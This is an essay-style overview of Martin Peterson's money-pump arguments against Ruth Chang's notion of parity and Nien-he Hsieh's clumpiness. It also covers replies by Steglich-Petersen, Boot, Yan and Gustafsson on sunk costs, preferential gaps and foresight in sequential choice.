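# Martin Peterson's money-pump argument against parity and clumpiness

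## What it means for two options to be on a par

In *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice* (2007), Martin Peterson argues against views on which two options can be comparable in value even though neither is better and they are not equally good in the ordinary sense. He claims that an agent who accepts such a view and a few plausible premises can make a series of permitted choices and end with a sure loss. He is responding to Ruth Chang, who holds that two options can be "on a par", and Nien-he Hsieh, who groups options into "clumps" whose members count as equally good at the level of precision the comparison calls for.

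Most philosophers have assumed that if two things are comparable, the first is better than the second, worse, or equally good. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis. Part of its appeal is that lengths and weights work this way, since one stick is longer than another, shorter, or the same length. A comparison of value also needs a covering value, which is the respect in which the two things are compared. Mozart can be better than Michelangelo only in some respect, such as creativity or skill at chess. A covering value often has several aspects. "Goodness as a career" includes the salary, the interest of the work and the time it leaves for a family, and it may consist of nothing more than such aspects. Hard cases arise when one option does better on some aspects and the other does better on the rest.

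### The small-improvement argument

One of Chang's examples is a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, where the covering value is how good each tastes to the person drinking it. The coffee is sharp and pungent, the tea soothing and fragrant. The drinker judges that neither tastes better. So far the two could simply be equally good, but a small change to the tea tests that idea:

1. The tea tastes neither better nor worse than the coffee.
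2. A slightly more fragrant tea tastes better than the original tea.
3. The more fragrant tea does not taste better than the coffee.
4. So the original tea and the coffee were not equally good.

The last step relies on a principle that Chang states in *Hard Choices* (2017): if two things are equally good, either can replace the other in any comparison. If the tea and the coffee were equally good, anything better than the tea would also be better than the coffee. Sticks of equal length work this way, since lengthening one slightly makes it longer than the other. The drinks do not, so they are not equally good, and none of the three traditional relations holds between them. Ronald de Sousa published a version of this argument in 1974, and Joseph Raz later made it well known. Its defenders usually concluded that the two options could not be compared at all.

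Chang uses drinks as her example because a person has authority over how a drink tastes to her. It would be odd to insist that one of the cups really tastes better to her but that she can never find out which. With two careers, a critic can reply that the person judging is merely unsure which is better, because very different careers are hard to weigh.

Chang offers a more abstract version for cases where nobody has that kind of authority. Take two very different careers, X and Y, and vary the salary of X. X is better than Y if its salary is high enough, and worse if its salary is low enough. Suppose that adding a single dollar can never turn X from worse than Y into better than Y. Then at some salary X is neither better nor worse than Y. They are not equally good at that salary either, because if they were, fifty cents more would make X better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and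 those two salaries are only a dollar apart. This version requires no judgment about any particular pair of careers, but its premise about the dollar raises a worry about vagueness.

### Rival readings of the hard cases

Philosophers disagree about how the coffee and the tea compare. On the first reading, one drink is better or they are exactly equal, but the drinker cannot tell which. Chang's appeal to taste makes this hard to believe of drinks, and she argues that the reading is often unconvincing in other cases too. For example, a hiring committee that has carefully studied two candidates' work may have evidence that neither shows more talent, which is different from not knowing who does.

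A second reading is that the comparison is vague. "Better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that it is neither true nor false that the tea is better. John Broome is the best-known defender of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, critics have produced many counterexamples to the principle on which his main argument depends, but the view still has supporters, partly because everyone already accepts that vagueness exists, and accepting a new value relation is a bigger step.

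On the third reading the options are incomparable. Chang explains this by distinguishing positive from negative relations. "Better than" describes a way in which two things are related, while "not worse than" describes only a way in which they are not. Two options are incomparable when no positive relation holds between them. This definition leaves open how many positive relations there are, which is why the dispute with Chang is not merely verbal. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would have to call two equally good things incomparable, which would be a mistake.

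Derek Parfit and James Griffin proposed rough equality. Parfit's example is a literary prize with two poets and a novelist in the running. Suppose the novelist is neither better nor worse than one of the poets, and the other poet has a slight edge over that one. It need not follow that this stronger poet beats the novelist. Parfit thought such comparisons are imprecise in themselves, even for a judge who knows all the facts. Chang interprets him as keeping the three traditional relations and allowing each a rough form as well as a precise one, but Parfit said so little that this interpretation is open to doubt. Chang (2005) reports in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that, in practice, Parfit would treat roughly equal options like incomparable ones, while Griffin would treat them like equal ones.

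Chang's own answer is parity, a fourth positive relation. On her view, the coffee and the tea are comparable because they are on a par, though neither is better and they are not equally good. In *Hard Choices* she describes parity as a difference in value that has a size but no direction. When one option is better, the difference favours it, and when two are equally good, the difference is zero. There is a real difference in how good the coffee and the tea taste, but it favours neither. This describes parity more than it defines it, and Erik Carlson's *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness* calls her positive account of the relation sketchy.

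Ruth Chang argues for parity by elimination. The small-improvement argument rules out the three traditional relations, the Chaining Argument rules out incomparability, and a third argument rules out vagueness, so only a fourth relation is left. In the Chaining Argument, Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and dreadful sculptor, so the two are comparable. A series of small improvements would make Talentlessi as creative as Michelangelo. If no single small improvement can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

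This argument resembles a sorites, the puzzle in which one more pound never makes a poor man rich, so nobody is ever rich. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) poses a dilemma for Chang. If the line between sculptors who are comparable with Mozart and those who are not is blurred, her premise about small improvements would seem compelling even if it were false, just as the premise about the pound does. If the line is sharp, her premise simply denies what her opponent believes, and the chain adds nothing. Chang does argue against vagueness, but her target is the view that Mozart and Michelangelo are themselves a borderline case, whereas Elson's objection concerns the edges of the region they lie in. His objection seems right, and it leaves parity without one of the main arguments for it, though Elson says he has not shown parity to be false.

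Peterson can stay out of this dispute, because his claim is conditional: if two options are on a par, trouble follows.

### From value to preference

Decision theorists usually describe an agent by what she prefers, whatever the value of the things themselves. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, writes X ≿ Y when an agent likes X at least as much as Y, and builds the other notions from that one:

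- She prefers X to Y if X ≿ Y and it is not the case that Y ≿ X.
- She is indifferent between them if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X.
- She has a preferential gap between them if neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X.

Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. It allows preference and indifference but rules out pairs for which neither holds.

In a single choice between an apple and an orange, a gap looks just like indifference, since the agent has no preference either way. Gustafsson notes that one could relabel every indifference of an orthodox agent as a gap without making her any easier to exploit. Completeness therefore has practical content only if something distinguishes the two states, and a souring does this. A souring of the apple, A-, is the apple made certainly worse in one way the agent cares about and otherwise the same, for example the apple with a ten-cent fee. If she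 was indifferent between the apple and the orange, any fee makes her prefer the orange. If she had a gap, some fee leaves it open: she prefers A to A-, but still has no preference between A- and the orange. Gustafsson stipulates this, and counts a supposed gap as indifference if every souring would close it. The test is the small-improvement argument with a worsening in place of the improvement, where the plain tea is a souring of the fragrant one.

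Parity is nevertheless different from a preferential gap. Chang thinks parity reveals an attitude to options other than preferring one, preferring the other or being indifferent. Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks two options are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one. On his account, an agent can recognise that coffee and tea are on a par, happen to prefer coffee, and have no preferential gap. Parity gives an agent a reason to think a gap reasonable but does not require her to have one.

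Expected-utility theory has no room for a gap. On this theory there is a function *u* that gives every possible outcome *o* a number, and an agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when the average of those numbers, weighted by probability, is at least as high for X:

$$\sum_o u(o)\,p_X(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o u(o)\,p_Y(o)$$

Each option thus gets a single number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is greater. If the coffee gets a 5 and the drinker prefers neither cup, the tea must also get a 5. The more fragrant tea gets a higher number, say 5.1, so she would have to prefer it to the coffee, but she does not.

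Ranges would represent these options better than single numbers. Suppose the coffee's value ranges from 4 to 8, the plain tea's from 5 to 6 and the fragrant tea's from 5.1 to 6.1. If one option is better than another when both ends of its range are higher, the fragrant tea is better than the plain tea, but neither tea is better or worse than the coffee, because both teas' ranges fall inside the coffee's. Chang showed in her 2005 article that, on some modest assumptions, this is the only rule for ranges that allows for parity, though she doubted that it captures every case. Either way, a theorist who adopts ranges has abandoned standard expected-utility theory.

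### Money pumps

Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity are four axioms that together yield expected-utility theory for options with finitely many possible outcomes. One way to defend such an axiom is to show that an agent who violates it will pay for something she could have kept for free. A money pump is a series of offers that leads her to do this.

The simplest case involves preferences that run in a circle. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example in 1955, and Gustafsson retells it. A job candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The alternatives are contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the better title matters more to him than an extra $500. But he prefers C to A, because an extra $1,000 matters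 more to him than the title. The dean offers to replace A with C for $20, and he pays. He then pays another $20 to replace C with B, and $20 more to replace B with A. He now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same offers.

The fees can be arbitrarily small, and one fee is enough. If the candidate prefers A to B at all, there should be some price he would pay to have A instead of B. The dean needs to charge that price only on the last trade, and the candidate then ends with A- when he could have kept A.

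People often make losing choices without being irrational, so a money-pump argument has to rule out innocent explanations of the loss. The candidate's loss is not bad luck, because he loses however the world turns out. He also loses by his own standards, since A- is worse than A in a way he cares about. (Someone who did not care about money would not be irrational to give it away.) But he might lose out of ignorance, since a trader who knows more than his customer can exploit almost anyone. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know every offer in advance. If the agent still ends up paying for what he could have kept, the fault must lie in his preferences or in how he acts on them. Gustafsson concedes that the dean's scheme fails this test as it stands, because a candidate who knows all the offers can see where they lead and turn one down.

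An agent with a preferential gap is harder for the dean to exploit. She prefers the fragrant tea to the plain one but has no preference between either tea and the coffee. Her preferences do not form a cycle, and they never require her to swap coffee for tea or tea for coffee. To show that she too can end with a sure loss, Peterson has to use swaps that she is merely permitted to make. His central premise is therefore that when two options are on a par, an agent may choose either.

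## Peterson's two money pumps

Peterson's central premise is that value guides choice. In *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice* he spells this out as three rules:

- If one option is more valuable than another, an agent may not choose the less valuable one (the better-option rule).
- If two options are equally valuable, she may choose either (the equality rule).
- If two options are on a par, or belong to the same clump, she may also choose either (the parity rule).

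The better-option rule requires the agent to pay a small fee to swap a worse thing for a better one, provided the better one is still better after the fee. Satisficers would object, because they hold that passing up the best option is sometimes not a mistake. Chang does not favor satisficing, but she doubts that anyone can rule it out simply by defining "better" as "what one must choose".

The equality rule is harmless on its own because, as Chang points out, someone who keeps swapping equally good things always ends with something as good as what she started with. So permission to choose either of two options cannot by itself create a money pump. The parity rule gives the same permission in cases where a small improvement to one option does not make it better than the other, and Peterson's argument depends on both features.

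The parity rule is hard to reject outright. If an agent may choose neither of two options on a par, she goes wrong whatever she does. If she may choose only one, something should favour it, and by hypothesis nothing does. Believers in parity have a further reason to accept the rule. Chang thinks parity matters largely because it makes justified choice possible in hard cases, where people might otherwise conclude that the options are incomparable and that reason cannot guide their choice. Parity could hardly do this unless it permitted agents to choose either option. Chang calls the idea that one may choose either option "roughly right", though she then qualifies it.

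Joshua Gert, whom Chang was answering, ties value to choice even more closely. He suggests that "better" means roughly "to be chosen, on pain of having made a mistake", and that two options are on a par when choosing either is no mistake and this can remain true after one is slightly improved. On that view, Peterson's rules are nearly true by definition. Chang replies that how two things compare is distinct from how a person should respond to them, so any link between the two needs an argument. She can therefore question Peterson's rules without contradicting herself.

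One can also ask whether an agent with a preferential gap between two options "may" choose either. Gustafsson thinks that choosing either one is neither rationally permitted nor irrational. He calls an act irrational only if doing it is not permitted but not doing it is, and neither choice meets that condition because neither option is permitted. He adds that the difference does not matter for money pumps. He seems right, because Peterson's argument needs an agent who can accept each swap without being irrational, and the agent can do this on both views.

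### The pump against parity

Suppose that A is a ticket to a concert, B is a ticket to a play, and A+ is the concert ticket plus one dollar. A+ is better than A, and B is on a par with both. The agent begins with A+, and a trader makes her three offers.

| Offer | How the options compare | What the rules imply | What she then has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap A+ for B | They are on a par | She may accept, by the parity rule | B |
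| Swap B for A | They are on a par | She may accept, by the parity rule | A |
| Pay 50 cents to swap A for A+ | A+ is better than A, even after the fee | She must accept, by the better-option rule | A+, less 50 cents |

She has paid 50 cents for something she already had. The trader has given up nothing and can start again. She loses each fee whichever ticket she holds, so it need not affect how she compares the tickets in the next round. After a hundred rounds she would have lost $50.

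The scheme depends on B being on a par with both A+ and A. The better-option rule forbids her from swapping A+ directly for A, but she can swap A+ for B and then B for A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B and she would have refused the first swap.

She is also harmed before she pays the fee. She began with a concert ticket and a dollar, and after the second swap she has only a concert ticket. A satisficer who decided that a plain ticket was good enough could decline the last offer, but she would then be a dollar worse off instead of 50 cents. Paying the fee is sensible by that point, and any mistake lies in the two swaps.

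Little of this depends on Chang's version of parity. The pump requires only that an agent may choose either of two options and that a difference of a dollar does not determine which to choose. So Peterson also directs his argument at "roughly equal" options. Griffin would treat these like equal options, so he would have to permit both swaps.

The later offers have to come as a surprise. If the agent knew from the start that all three were coming, a defender of parity could say that she was irrational to begin trades that she knew might leave her worse off. Her mistake would then be carelessness about the future, and her belief in parity could still be reasonable. This criticism does not apply when each offer seems to be the last, because she simply compares two tickets, finds them on a par and picks one.

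Making the second offer a surprise creates its own problem, because the agent no longer meets Gustafsson's condition that she know every offer in advance. Still, she knows more than the usual victim of a swindle. When the trader offers her A for B, she knows that she recently had A+ and that A is worth a dollar less. The only thing she didn't know at the first swap was that a second offer would follow. Gustafsson thinks this matters a great deal, and he objects that Peterson's case for permitting the first trade assumes myopic choice.

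### Hsieh's clumps

In *Equality, Clumpiness and Incomparability*, Hsieh (2005) wants to account for hard cases without a fourth value relation, and argues that some values are "clumpy". His example is a teacher grading essays. Two essays that both get a B may differ in many ways, and one may be slightly better argued, but for grading they count as equally good. If the teacher were awarding a prize, she would have to look more closely, and the same two essays might no longer count as equal. The purpose of the comparison determines how precise it has to be, and the precision determines which essays fall into the same clump.

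His motive becomes clearer in a later paper, *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?* (Hsieh 2007), which defends comparativism, the view that facts about how options compare determine what a person rationally ought to choose. Comparativists have often used a fourth relation to handle hard cases, but he thinks many people would be unwilling to accept one, because they would have to deny that "at least as good as" is transitive. The drinks from Chang's example show how transitivity could fail. Suppose that one thing is at least as good as another whenever the two are comparable and the first is not worse. Then the plain tea is at least as good as the coffee, and the coffee is at least as good as the fragrant tea, but the plain tea is not at least as good as the fragrant tea. A believer in parity can avoid this by using "at least as good as" only for things that are better or equally good.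 She must then accept that the coffee and the plain tea are comparable even though neither is at least as good as the other.

Neither problem arises with clumps. If all three drinks belong to one clump, each is at least as good as the others for the purpose at hand.

Chang thinks Hsieh gets this result by changing what "equally good" means. On his account, A, B and A+ can all belong to the same clump even though A+ is better than A. A and B are then equally good, and so are A+ and B. "This is not equality as we know it," she writes. If equality worked this way, the last step of the small-improvement argument would fail.

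Hsieh can answer that the comparisons differ in precision. A+ and B are equally good at a coarse level, while A+ is better than A at a finer one. Chang replies that this would block inferences that everyone accepts. Mozart was a greater creative genius than Salieri, and Salieri was a greater one than Talentlessi, a dreadful sculptor, so Mozart was greater than Talentlessi. The inference seems sound even though one can compare two musicians more precisely than a musician and a sculptor. If each comparison held only at its own level of precision, it would be unclear why anything follows from combining them.

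Comparisons of essays at two levels of precision can be combined safely when both come from the same underlying scale. Suppose letter grades come from marks out of 100, so that an essay with a higher mark never gets a lower grade. If essay x has a higher mark than essay y, and y has a higher grade than essay z, then x must also have a higher grade than z.

Hard cases, however, seem to lack such a scale. Nobody knows how to mark Mozart and Michelangelo out of 100 for creativity, and if somebody did, comparing them would not be a hard case. Clumps look natural in the essay example because essays can be marked on such a scale, unlike the cases Hsieh set out to explain.

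### The pump against clumps

The pump against parity does not work on the teacher without changes, because it relied on an item, B, that the agent could exchange for both a better thing and a worse one. In a note to his article, Peterson assumes that Hsieh would not allow any object to belong to more than one clump. Hsieh does not state this condition, but Peterson remarks that constructing a money pump would be trivial without it. If an essay belonged to one clump with a better essay and to another with a worse one, the teacher could swap her way down from the better to the worse and then pay to get the better one back.

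Given Peterson's condition and a fixed level of precision, the clumps divide the essays as letter grades do. Every essay has exactly one grade, so if x has the same grade as y, and y the same grade as z, then x has the same grade as z. The teacher can swap essays within a grade any number of times without reaching one that she would pay to exchange for the essay she started with.

Peterson therefore has to let the precision change. Essays x, y and z all have the same grade, and the teacher holds x. She swaps x for y and then y for z, which is permissible because the three count as equally good. Then her purpose changes and requires a more precise comparison. At the new level of precision, x is better than z, so she pays to get x back. For example, x might have a mark of 68, y 66 and z 64, all within the range for a B. She is indifferent among the three while only the grade matters, but once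 the marks matter she would pay 50 cents to have the 68 instead of the 64.

Each pump has two free swaps and then a payment, but the teacher's pump does not need essay y in the way the ticket pump needs the play. The teacher could have exchanged x directly for z, because they had the same grade, and lost just as much once the precision changed. The agent in the ticket case loses because of how the three options compare with one another, while the teacher loses because the comparison changes halfway through.

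### Changing circumstances

The philosopher Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen based a 2012 reply to Peterson on this point. He argued that the teacher loses because her circumstances change, which alters how the essays rank, and that such a loss does not show irrationality. He compared her case to one about a sleeping bag. Suppose, for instance, that a camper has a warm sleeping bag and expects mild nights. She exchanges it for a thinner one that would work equally well in mild weather. Then the forecast turns to frost, and she pays to get the warm one back. She has paid for something she had at the start, but each trade was reasonable when she made it.

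The camper need not believe in clumps or parity. She could be a perfect maximizer of expected utility who gives the two bags the same utility in mild weather and different utilities in frost. If her loss proved her irrational, it would count against every theory on which a thing's value depends on the situation, including any sensible one. A money pump is also supposed to produce a loss however the world turns out, but the camper loses only because the weather changes. If the nights stay mild, the thinner bag serves her just as well and she has no reason to pay.

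The objection that both women should have been more careful helps the defence. If the camper thought frost was possible, she had a reason to keep the warm bag, since it was as good in mild weather and better in cold. Likewise, a teacher who thought she might later need the exact marks should not have given up the essay with the highest mark for nothing. So if she foresees the change, the essays are not equally good to hold and she does not swap. If she does not foresee it, her loss is like the camper's.

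Peterson could try to remove the analogy with the weather. Hsieh ties precision to purpose, and a purpose can change while everything outside the teacher's head stays the same. For example, the teacher might finish grading and, though nobody has announced a prize, decide for her own interest to work out which essay is best. She would then want x back.

This change does not make her irrational either, because it resembles a change of taste. Someone who sells her piano because she has no interest in playing, and buys it back a year later when she wants to learn, has lost money without being unreasonable at either time. The case would be different if the teacher's purposes shifted whenever a trader asked a new question. He could talk about grades while she gave up the good essay and about marks when he wanted his fee, and he could do this repeatedly. A teacher who let him would be at fault for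 taking up and dropping her aims so easily, but Hsieh's account does not require anyone to do that.

However, nothing needs to change if clumps are understood so that the level of precision depends on which two things the agent is comparing, as Chang's remark about musicians and sculptors suggests. Two concert tickets call for a fine comparison, so A+ is better than A, but a concert and a play call for a coarse one, so B counts as equally good as each of them. The trader can then make the same three offers as before. The equality rule permits both swaps, and the better-option rule requires the payment. The agent's one purpose throughout is to have a good evening, so Steglich-Petersen's reply does not excuse her choices.

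Hsieh can avoid this by saying that a purpose sets a single level of precision for every pair. If the level is coarse, A+, A and B are all equally good, and the agent has no reason to pay for the dollar. If it is fine enough for the dollar to count, she has to compare B with the concert tickets at that level too. But then the original puzzle returns, because A+ is better than A and still seems neither better nor worse than B. So if purpose alone fixes the precision, clumpiness avoids the pump but does not explain the judgments about coffee and tea that made a fourth relation tempting.

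Steglich-Petersen's reply works against the essay pump as Peterson built it, but it does not help Chang, because in the ticket case the options, the agent's purpose and the ranking are the same at the last offer as at the first. A+ was better than A both when she gave it up and when she paid to get it back. A believer in parity who wants to permit the first swap must therefore object to the second. Chang does this by arguing that an agent who has turned down A+ for B may no longer exchange B for A.

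## Whether earlier choices limit later ones

Chang described much the same trap in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, two years before Peterson's paper appeared. Her version has only the first two steps of the ticket pump, in which the agent takes B over A+ and then A over B. Chang calls this a value pump because the agent loses value whether or not she pays a fee.

Chang answers that the second choice was not permissible. Having passed up A+ for B, the agent may no longer choose A over B. If she had acquired B in some other way, she could have chosen either. Chang admits that it sounds paradoxical to say that an agent may choose either option and also that she may not choose A. She thinks the paradox disappears once we see that the permission applies to the choice considered alone, while the prohibition applies to the same choice as part of a series.

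This leaves Peterson's better-option rule and equality rule unchanged and adds a proviso to his parity rule. The proviso has to cover more than Chang's example. Suppose C is a ballet ticket on a par with all the other tickets. The agent could swap A+ for B, B for C, and C for A. A ban only on swapping B for A would not stop her. The amended rule should be that an agent may choose either of two options on a par unless the one she chooses is worse than something she has already passed up. Under this rule, the agent in Peterson's pump keeps her play ticket at the second offer and never has a reason to pay the fee. The rule requires no foresight, so it protects her even when every offer comes as a surprise.

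### Three kinds of permission

Chang also uses the pump as evidence that parity exists. She imagines a function that takes a pair of options and gives the rational choice between them. It might pick out one option, permit both, or give no answer. These results seem to match "better", "equally good" and "incomparable", which leaves nothing for parity to do. But if the function also covers series of choices, Chang argues, "it is rationally permissible to choose either" can mean three different things:

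- If the options are equally good, the agent may choose either, whatever her other choices are.
- If they are incomparable, the function gives no answer, and so choosing either is no mistake.
- If they are on a par, she may choose either, but only given certain assumptions about her other choices.

On Chang's view, neither equality nor incomparability can produce the conditional permission in the last case, so a fourth relation must.

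Boot (2008) replies in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* that the story works just as well if "incomparable" replaces "on a par" throughout. If A and B are incomparable, A is not worse than B, so the agent may take it. But to avoid the pump, she too must let her earlier choices limit her later ones. Chang concedes in a footnote that incomparable options can also create pumps, but she sets those cases aside as a different puzzle because the function yields no answer at all in them. Boot doubts that this distinction matters, since in both cases the agent has no overriding reason to take one option rather than the other. He also points out that Chang now has to meet a challenge she had earlier put to believers in incomparability, which was to explain, without an ad hoc rule, why it is irrational for agents to let themselves be pumped.

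Boot's objection succeeds against using the pump as evidence for parity. The pump distinguishes parity from equality, but the small-improvement argument had already done that. To distinguish parity from incomparability, Chang needs the further claim, which she defends in *Hard Choices*, that a person who selects between incomparable options is not exercising rational agency. The pump gives no one a new reason to favour parity in hard cases, because it supports parity over incomparability only for people who accept this claim, and they already have such a reason.

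### A clash of three principles

Chang's constraint could still be correct even if it is no evidence for parity. Leo Yan, in *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*, provides a way to test it. He considers options that seem neither better nor worse than each other nor equally good, whatever the explanation, and sets out three principles that he finds plausible:

- **The loss principle.** Where no risk is involved, it is less rational to make a series of choices that one knows will end in something worse than another available series would bring than to make a series of which one does not know this.
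- **The step principle.** One series of choices can be more rational than another only if some of its individual choices are more rational.
- **The availability principle.** Where only value matters, one option can be more rational to choose than another only if the options now available compare in a way that favours it.

Yan compares two histories to show that the three are inconsistent. In terms of the tickets, let B+ be the play ticket plus a dollar, and suppose every concert ticket is on a par with every play ticket. The agent knows from the start which choices she will face.

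| | First choice | She takes | Second choice | Under Chang's constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First history | A+ or B | B | B or A | She may not take A, which is worse than A+ |
| Second history | A or B+ | A | A or B | She may not take B, which is worse than B+ |

In the first history, if she switches to A, she knowingly ends with a plain concert ticket when she could have had the same ticket and a dollar. If she keeps B, she does not end with anything worse than she could have had. Switching is therefore less rational than staying, by the loss principle. Both series begin with the same step, so the step principle implies that the difference lies in the second choice, and that keeping B is more rational than taking A. It then follows from the availability principle that the comparison between A and B favours B. The same reasoning in the second history implies that the comparison favours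 A. But the two tickets are the same in both histories, and the comparison cannot favour each over the other.

Unlike Peterson, Yan does not assume that an agent may choose either of two options on a par. Yan's principles only rank choices as more or less rational. Rejecting Peterson's assumption is therefore not enough to avoid the clash, which would remain even if no choice between such options were fully rational.

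Chang's constraint requires the agent to keep B in the first history and A in the second. Chang therefore has to reject the availability principle, and the strength of her position depends on the case for rejecting that principle rather than another.

One could reject the step principle instead. Gustafsson discusses a suggestion by Rabinowicz that would support this. Suppose a person with a preferential gap is undecided between two complete rankings, one that puts the play above both concert tickets and one that puts it below both. Swapping A+ for B makes sense on the first ranking, and swapping B for A makes sense on the second. But both rankings put A+ above A, so neither ranking justifies both swaps. This explains well why the series looks worse than either swap alone.

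It does not settle what the agent should do when she holds B and someone offers her A. Yan argues that if the verdict on the series never overrides the verdict on the single choice, it has no bearing on what she should do. If it sometimes does, then what she should do depends on something besides the available options, and the availability principle is false. If there is no overall verdict, she faces a great many conflicting verdicts, because each choice completes many series, the longest of which contains every choice she has ever made.

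Yan himself rejects the loss principle. He imagines two parents who choose on behalf of their child and have the same preferences about what the child gets. The first parent picks the concert or the play. The second decides whether to keep that ticket or switch to a slightly worse version of the other one. Whatever one parent does, the other cannot get a better result by changing only her own choice, yet the child can still end up with a worse ticket than the parents could have secured together. Yan thinks that neither parent is irrational if this happens, whether or not the second knows what the first chose. He then replaces the two parents with one person at two times. Since the parents are no less rational for ending up with the worse ticket, he concludes that a person can pump herself without being any less rational either.

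Brian Hedden made a similar comparison earlier, likening a pumped agent to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Gustafsson objects that the two players want different things, while one person's earlier and later selves have the same preferences. The later self also knows what the earlier one did, so the two should be able to coordinate. Yan's parents do have the same preferences, so only the point about knowledge affects his example. When the parents choose simultaneously, the second has an excuse, because she cannot base her choice on the first parent's. She loses that excuse once she knows what the first parent passed up. Yan says that she still has no reason to stay, because neither of the tickets in front of her is better. But this relies on the availability principle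 again, so the example will not persuade anyone who doubts that principle.

### Sunk costs

The main argument for the availability principle is that passed-up options are sunk costs, which an agent cannot recover. Yan borrows an example from David Ramsey Steele, in which Hillary has paid for half a canal. If a half-canal made by nature would not be worth completing, hers is not worth completing just because she paid for it. Yan then compares two people who each hold a cup of coffee. One turned down the more fragrant tea to get it, and the other was given it. If someone now offers both the plain tea, it is hard to see why only the first should have a reason to refuse.

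Gustafsson makes the same objection. He relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a step depends only on the options still available. Once the agent holds B, A+ is "just a sunk cost". He adds that if she ends with A, she has no reason to regret the second swap, because she gave up only B, which she does not prefer to A. She has reason to regret the first swap, in which she gave up A+.

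Chang's constraint also has odd results in ordinary life. Suppose a graduate turns down a law firm's offer of $100,000 a year in March and accepts a teaching post that is on a par with it. In June, before either job has begun, the firm asks again but offers $99,000. Under the constraint, she must not accept. A classmate who has accepted an identical teaching post but never heard from the firm in March may accept the same $99,000 offer.

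A defender of Chang can reply that this is not the usual sunk-cost mistake. Finishing a worthless canal is worse for Hillary than stopping, but an agent who refuses A and keeps B does not take a worse option. Hillary's money is also gone whatever she does, while the agent holding B is so far no worse off, since B is not worse than A+. The agent ends up worse off than she could have been only if she takes A.

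Yan accepts that the cases differ in the first respect. He allows an agent to use a passed-up option as a tie-breaker, like a coin flip. If finishing the canal and abandoning it were equally good, Hillary could finish it because she had started. But he denies that she would have to, and a tie-breaker that an agent is free to ignore will not protect her from the pump. As for the second difference, the agent who keeps B avoids a loss only in comparison with A+, which she can no longer get. The defender still has to explain why that comparison should limit her choice.

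Perhaps passing up A+ makes ending with A a different outcome. The economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she prefers to decide by tossing a coin. Once the coin lands heads, she prefers to give the treat to Abigail, who won the toss. Gustafsson explains that getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from getting it unfairly. A defender of Chang needs a similar difference between having A and having A after passing up A+.

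*The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* (2020) suggests a reason to let earlier choices limit later ones. Nearly everyone wants to tell a flattering story about themselves, which is a reasonable desire, and honouring sunk costs can help them do so. Someone who gave up a dollar to see a play and then went to the concert anyway has a slightly embarrassing story to tell. If the embarrassment matters enough to make A worse than B for her, the better-option rule already requires her to keep B. If she does not care about it, she still has no reason to refuse A. Gustafsson goes further and argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been pumped.

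Chang's later work on commitment offers a better answer. In *Hard Choices* she argues that when options are on a par, an agent can put her will behind some feature of one option and so create a new reason to choose that option. An agent who took the play ticket because she committed herself to an evening at the theatre may now have more reason to keep it than to take A. Her reason is the commitment, not a wish to make up for a lost dollar. This need not conflict with Yan's availability principle, which he restricts to choices where only value matters.

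But commitment cannot support a general prohibition. Chang says that a person can undo a commitment, even in the next moment, and that it is also rational to "drift" into an option without committing to it. An agent who drifted into choosing the play, or who has since lost her enthusiasm for it, may therefore take A. The graduate may change her mind in June for the same reason. Commitment can explain why many people would refuse the second swap, but Chang's constraint requires everyone to refuse it, and that stronger claim still lacks a good defence.

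Chang thus gives up the availability principle, and Yan gives up the loss principle. Gustafsson keeps decision-tree separability and agrees that an agent who knowingly pays for what she could have kept for free has made a mistake somewhere. He also holds that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice, but only if the agent's preferences are rational. He instead gives up the assumption that a rational agent can have a preferential gap. He argues against that assumption by considering an agent who knows in advance every offer she will get.

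## Foresight, completeness and expected utility

Gustafsson objects that Peterson's ticket pump permits the agent to lose without requiring her to, and that it works only if she does not look ahead. He has built a pump that he thinks avoids both faults, and he uses it to defend completeness, the axiom that rules out preferential gaps.

The complaint about permission relies on a distinction that Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza drew in 2010. In a forcing pump, rationality requires the agent to take every step toward the loss, whereas in a permitting pump she may take every step or stop. Peterson's pump only permits the loss, because the agent may refuse either of the first two swaps. If she accepts the play ticket and then stops, the trader has exchanged one ticket for another and collected no fee. Gustafsson concludes that such pumps are implausible as ways of taking people's money.

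This does little to weaken Peterson's argument, which does not require the trader to get rich. He objects to any theory that permits every step in a series that ends in a sure loss. Gustafsson agrees that an agent with rational preferences must go wrong at one of the steps, so the remaining question is which one.

### Looking ahead

Suppose the agent holds A, a concert ticket. She can keep it, or give it up for a choice between B, a play ticket, and A-, the concert ticket minus a dollar. She knows all this from the start. She prefers A to A- but has a preferential gap between B and either version of the concert ticket. If she gives up A and then picks A-, she has lost a dollar for nothing.

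A myopic agent has no preference between A and B, so she may swap A for B. An agent who uses backward induction considers the later choice first. She has no preference between A- and B, so she cannot rule out picking A-. Giving up A might therefore leave her with something worse than A, and it cannot get her anything she likes better. Gustafsson concludes that she should keep A. He calls this reasoning precautionary backward induction. It forbids choosing one option over another if the first might turn out worse than the second and the second could not turn out worse than the first.

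He also derives the verdict from more basic principles. Suppose she gives up A and then picks A-. One of these choices must have been irrational. The later one was not, by decision-tree separability, because A was no longer available and she did not prefer B to A-. So giving up A was irrational. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent actually does afterwards, so giving up A was irrational even if she goes on to pick B.

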